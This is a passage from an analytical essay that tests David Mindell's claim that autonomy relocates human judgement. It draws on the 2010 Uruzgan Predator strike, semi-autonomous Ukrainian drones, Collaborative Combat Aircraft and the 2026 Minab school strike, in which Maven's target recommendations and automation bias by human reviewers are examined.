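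The crew's squadron commander had tried to head off McHale's criticism by telephoning the inquiry team to defend the crew. An investigator took him through 19 passages in which the crew seemed set on confirming a target and 13 in which they had altered the screeners' assessments. In e-mails after the call, the commander argued that the controller in Khod had set the tone and "was already leaning extremely far forward". Gregory thinks both sides had a point, because other people had cast the vehicles as a threat before the Predator arrived and the crew then made the threat look worse.

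This is the strongest evidence against a comfortable reading of premise 4. The screeners saw children but had no say over the attack. The pilot could have passed on their reports unchanged, but he left the decision to the ground commander, who had the authority but could not see the scene. The helicopter crews fired believing that troops were already under attack. Each of them could, with some justification, blame someone else.

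Elish's thesis helps explain how that can happen. She spent fourteen months between 2010 and 2015 among Air Force officers, contractors and researchers at six places in the United States, and argues that new technologies tend to hide human labour rather than do away with it. Her view is close to Mindell's, and she developed some of her ideas in discussion with him at MIT. For Uruzgan she relies on McHale's file, in which she found that the captains nominally in charge were deeply confused about who was in command. Staff gave conflicting definitions of "hostile intent" and "positive identification", the tests a target had to meet, or said they didn't know what the terms meant. A colonel described the ground commander's position as "everything being painted for you". Published accounts still differ on who authorised the attack, with Elish naming the special operations command and Holder and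 Gregory the ground commander.

Some of the judgements that shaped the strike were made before the operation began. American forces could attack people who posed an "imminent" threat, and in 2005 the Bush administration had adopted a definition under which "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Holder argues that this gave the people watching the vehicles more room to treat a convoy miles away as a threat. This fits Mindell's remark about judgement passing to a group of people around a table months earlier, though here the gap was nearly five years. McHale did not include the people who drafted the definition in his list of causes.

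Premise 4 therefore holds in one sense. People made every choice that led to the deaths, and they made most of the important ones well away from the vehicles. But people in different services and on different continents shared the responsibility, so it did not all move from a cockpit to a control station. The punishments depended more on the lines of military authority than on how much each person had contributed to the mistake.

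A defender of Mindell can reply that this is bad organisation, which people can correct. Much in the file supports that. A senior officer awake in Kandahar, an agreed meaning for "hostile intent" or a call to a lawyer might each have stopped the attack. McChrystal ordered new training scenarios, standard terminology and a mobile team to retrain command posts. The problem also arises with crewed aircraft. In September 2009 a German commander near Kunduz ordered two American fighter jets to bomb fuel tankers hijacked by the Taliban. The pilots saw a crowd on their screens and proposed a show of force to scatter it, but the commander overruled them and declared "troops in contact", though his garrison was 10 kilometres away. The bombs killed at least 60 civilians and perhaps more than 140.

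The record of such corrections is discouraging, though. Coalition commanders had tightened the rules on air strikes in 2007, 2008 and 2009, each time after one or more strikes had killed dozens of civilians. The Kunduz bombing came two months after the third set of rules, and the Uruzgan strike came less than six months after Kunduz.

Holder and Elish also doubt that better procedure would fix the underlying problem. McHale found no breach of the rules of engagement. In Holder's reading, the people involved were so busy establishing the conditions for a lawful strike (weapons, men of military age, hostile movement) that nobody seriously asked whether the travellers might be civilians. Elish objects that the inquiry treated the deaths as a failure to follow procedure and did not examine the reasoning behind it. If they are right, a better-run headquarters might have followed procedure and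 still authorised the same attack. That seems too pessimistic, because a competent supervisor would have had good reason to pursue the screeners' reports. But their argument does mean that reform has to give somebody the job of arguing that the target is innocent, and McChrystal's published list of changes does not mention such a role.

Outsiders can debate how to divide the blame only because the transcript became public. The United States has since severely restricted what it releases about drone strikes, especially under the first Trump administration. Holder wants governments to publish such records routinely, including for strikes that seemed to go as planned.

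## Whether the argument holds for drones that act on their own

Premise 5 is a forecast about machines that Mindell had not yet seen. He put it vaguely to MIT News in May 2017, saying that the robots would stay linked to people "in some ways". He based this on a pattern he sees in the history of technology, in which autonomous systems lose some of their autonomy once people put them to work among other people, but he said in the same interview that history does not predict the future. In 2017 the Pentagon was just starting Project Maven, whose successor helped choose targets in Iran nine years later.

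Mindell had put the point more firmly in 2015, when he told IEEE Spectrum that human judgement tempered the machine's autonomy in every one of the 30 to 40 examples in his book. He added that a Defense Department report had found no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. He almost certainly meant *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, because Goldsmith's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* quotes nearly the same sentence from it.

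The board agreed with Mindell that people supervise every autonomous system "at some level", and that unmanned systems are valuable because they extend what people can do. But it wanted much more autonomy. It complained that the services were neglecting proven functions such as automatic takeoff and landing, and it expected better software to reduce staffing and let one person run several vehicles. Four years later, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and urged the Pentagon to speed up its use. Mindell's sources therefore expected machines to take over much of the operators' work.

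### What the middle of the scale means

Sheridan's ten levels describe how a person and a computer divide a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only if the person asks at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

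Taken literally, Mindell's "perfect five" is a machine that proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. He has in mind something more flexible, like Armstrong's landing. The difference matters a great deal for a weapon, because a targeting system that suggests a building and waits for approval is at level 5 whether the officer studies the building for an hour or glances at it for two seconds.

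The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to abandon such levels. It argued that ranking a machine draws attention away from how it works with its operator, and that a machine can be at several levels at once. A Reaper that has lost its link, for example, is near the top of the scale for navigation and at the bottom for firing a missile. The board proposed asking which decisions go to the computer and which to a person, at each stage of a mission and each level of command. These questions are close to Mindell's own about where the people are and what they are doing, and they are a better guide to the newer weapons than his number.

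### A weak reading and a strong one

The relocation claim has two readings, which are easy to confuse while a crew is flying the aircraft. On the weak reading, people are always involved somewhere, if only as the designers who set the machine's limits and the commanders who send it out. On the strong reading, a person considers the particular target before each use of force and decides whether to attack it.

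Evidence against the weak reading is hard to imagine. Even an ordinary landmine satisfies it, because engineers designed the mine, an officer ordered the minefield and a soldier buried the mine, though nobody decides whom it kills. The weak reading is still useful for answering people who talk as if technology acted by itself, and it gives investigators a reason to look for the humans involved. But it applies equally to a Reaper and a landmine, and most people who worry about autonomous weapons are worried about the difference between them.

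The strong reading could turn out to be false. Mindell's best argument, which he gave to IEEE Spectrum, is that full autonomy assumes engineers have understood the task and the environment completely before the trip begins, whereas people on the front line notice things that nobody foresaw. This is a good reason to keep a person in the decision, but much weaker evidence that armies will do so.

Self-driving cars offer a check on Mindell's forecasting. In the same interview, he expected fully autonomous vehicles only in niches with controlled conditions, such as college campuses and Disney World. That was too cautious, since robotaxis now operate on the streets of San Francisco. But he was right that people would remain involved. Robotaxis have remote staff, some of them in the Philippines, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*. In one incident, a remote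 operator told a Waymo car to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the video feed but had already turned red.

Other forecasters expected the military to go further. In 2014 a writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine described the Predator and Reaper as "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems". Some of these predictions now look wrong. In *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson recalls a British intelligence analyst who said in 2017 that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 the military had 1.28 million people on active duty, while the Pentagon's main programme for buying drones in bulk aimed to buy tens of thousands.

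### Attack drones that lose their link

Jamming is a major reason engineers in Ukraine have given small attack drones some autonomy. In a common design, an operator some miles away finds a target on the video feed and marks it. A computer on the drone then tracks the target and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link on the way. A Reaper that lost its link would fly to a preprogrammed area, whereas this kind of drone completes the attack.

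The operator authorises the strike, under the orders of his or her unit. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that "the direct impact is always carried out by the operator's command", to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company in the article gave the same account. Manufacturers have an interest in saying this, and they are not the soldiers who use the drones. But Matviyuk is more believable because he also gave a less flattering reason, that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. That reason will weaken as the software improves, and he said his company wants to use people "less and less" as operators.

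The strong reading still holds here, because somebody has looked at the target and chosen it. But once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack, whereas a Reaper's sensor operator can still move the laser off the target if a child walks into view. A soldier who fires an artillery shell can't divert it either, so the self-guiding drone is no worse in this respect than artillery, which is a very old weapon.

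The argument is harder to apply to a drone that finds its own target. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces a progression from the bombsights of the Second World War, through bombs that fly to coordinates, to target recognition now in development. With target recognition, the operator defines a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack them. The operator might specify armoured vehicles in a certain valley for the next hour. If the software then mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the weapon attacks within limits a person set, but nobody has judged whether that particular vehicle is a target. The weak reading is therefore still true of this weapon, but the strong reading is false.

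### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force wants to fly jet drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics, the maker of the Predator and Reaper, flew its prototype, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025, and Anduril flew its YFQ-44A that October. Software flies the aircraft and works out how to carry out a task, such as holding a position or searching an area. A person assigns the task, and the Air Force plans to put that person in a nearby fighter or at another control post. Air Force leaders have said that a human will decide when the aircraft uses its weapons.

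If they keep to that, the strong reading holds, and some of the work that Reaper crews do in Nevada will return to a cockpit, where the pilot will already be flying a fighter, perhaps under attack. According to Axios, Cummings found with earlier drones that supervising many at once can overwhelm operators, while quiet periods make them bored and less alert. A pilot who approves a shot while dodging a missile may have less attention for the decision than a Reaper crew would, despite being much closer to the fight.

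The Pentagon's rules don't guarantee the strong reading either. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and a commander could argue that defining the kill box met that standard.

Houston Cantwell, a retired general who flew and commanded uncrewed aircraft, wants the service to learn from its experience with the Predator and Reaper. The Mitchell Institute's 2025 podcast *The Future of Uncrewed Airpower* presents his view that some basic realities of flying without a pilot aboard will also shape the new aircraft. Because he knows the work, his view is modest support for premise 5. But plans and test flights are poor evidence of what crews will do in a war, and the Predator's history is a reason not to rely on them.

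### Maven and the school in Minab

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, software helped with an earlier step, choosing what to attack. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one display. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can list and rank targets, identify the unit best placed to strike each one and propose the munitions. From late 2024 it included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Commanders choose a target and a plan by clicking on the screen.

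American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, they hit more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These rates don't prove that anybody was careless, because many officers can review targets at the same time and the military had been compiling its list of fixed sites in Iran for decades.

On the first morning, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The building stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had been part of the base until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016.

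By June, the US government had publicly acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime.

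All the information about the cause comes from press reports, which rely mostly on unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays the Los Angeles Times's finding that an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst recorded the change in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database.

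In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials blamed the people who built the target lists. They said military lawyers normally examine the list, and reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti thinks AI might well have prevented the attack, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

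Bloomberg's later investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), attributed a larger role to the software. People involved in the Pentagon's review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, trusted its recommendations too much. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

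These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left a false record in the database, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and other people accepted it. Palantir could be right that the program worked as designed, but the design still matters, because cutting hours of work to minutes leaves less time for somebody to notice a playground.

### Present but not judging

The American military's answer to worries about Maven is that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", an official statement quoted in Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call at Minab. He may well be right, but a person can make the final call while exercising almost no judgement.

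Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House worries it could make approving targets "a mere formality". According to a 2024 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, people who cannot keep up with fast systems will approve decisions in bundles and defer to the machine, keeping only "an illusion of human control".

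The evidence from Iran is weaker than these warnings suggest. Bloomberg's sources said that *some* staff trusted Maven too much, and their account doesn't show how long anyone looked at the school. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that AI has not replaced people and that human judgement remained central to targeting. That may be true of most of the 13,000 targets, but an outsider can't tell without the records.

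The cognitive neuroscientist Maoz takes the worry further and applies ideas from research on human intention to AI. *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system at Minab had no hidden objective and was working from out-of-date information, a failure that engineers can measure. The reply is more convincing on the reported facts. The officer needed a current photograph and time to look at it. Perfect insight into the software's reasoning would have shown that it had found a Revolutionary Guard facility in the database, which would have given the officer no reason to object.

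A defender of Mindell can point out that people judged badly long before Maven, as the Predator crew did in Uruzgan after hours of watching. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. More time and more people are not enough to prevent such deaths.

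But in Uruzgan somebody did report the children, and the record shows who dismissed the report. At Minab the people whose job was to raise such doubts were largely missing. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that the month before its article, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

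This is a problem for the relocation claim, because some of the work did not move to other people. As Mindell would expect, judgement about the school did shift to people earlier in the process, such as the analysts who first entered the site in the database. But people also needed to check that old judgement against current conditions, and if the press accounts are right, nobody did so properly. Officials, not software, abolished the casualty team while they were expanding the use of Maven.

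People, rather than machines, also remain responsible. Air Force Times quotes Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, as saying that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". The principle is sound, but applying it requires knowing what the commander was told and how. After American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, the military told Airwars that it could not determine whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning. To test the strong reading, investigators would need at least that information, along with how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

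Mindell drew his examples from a period when armies had little choice but to keep people in the decision. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes this point about AI in general, saying that a few years ago humans decided because nothing else could, whereas the technology can now do everything from finding a target to attacking it. Mindell's examples still partly support his argument, because Armstrong and the Predator's crews did more than the machines required of them. Whether people keep judging each strike now depends much more on what governments require. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft them, but did not decide whether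 the rules would be binding.
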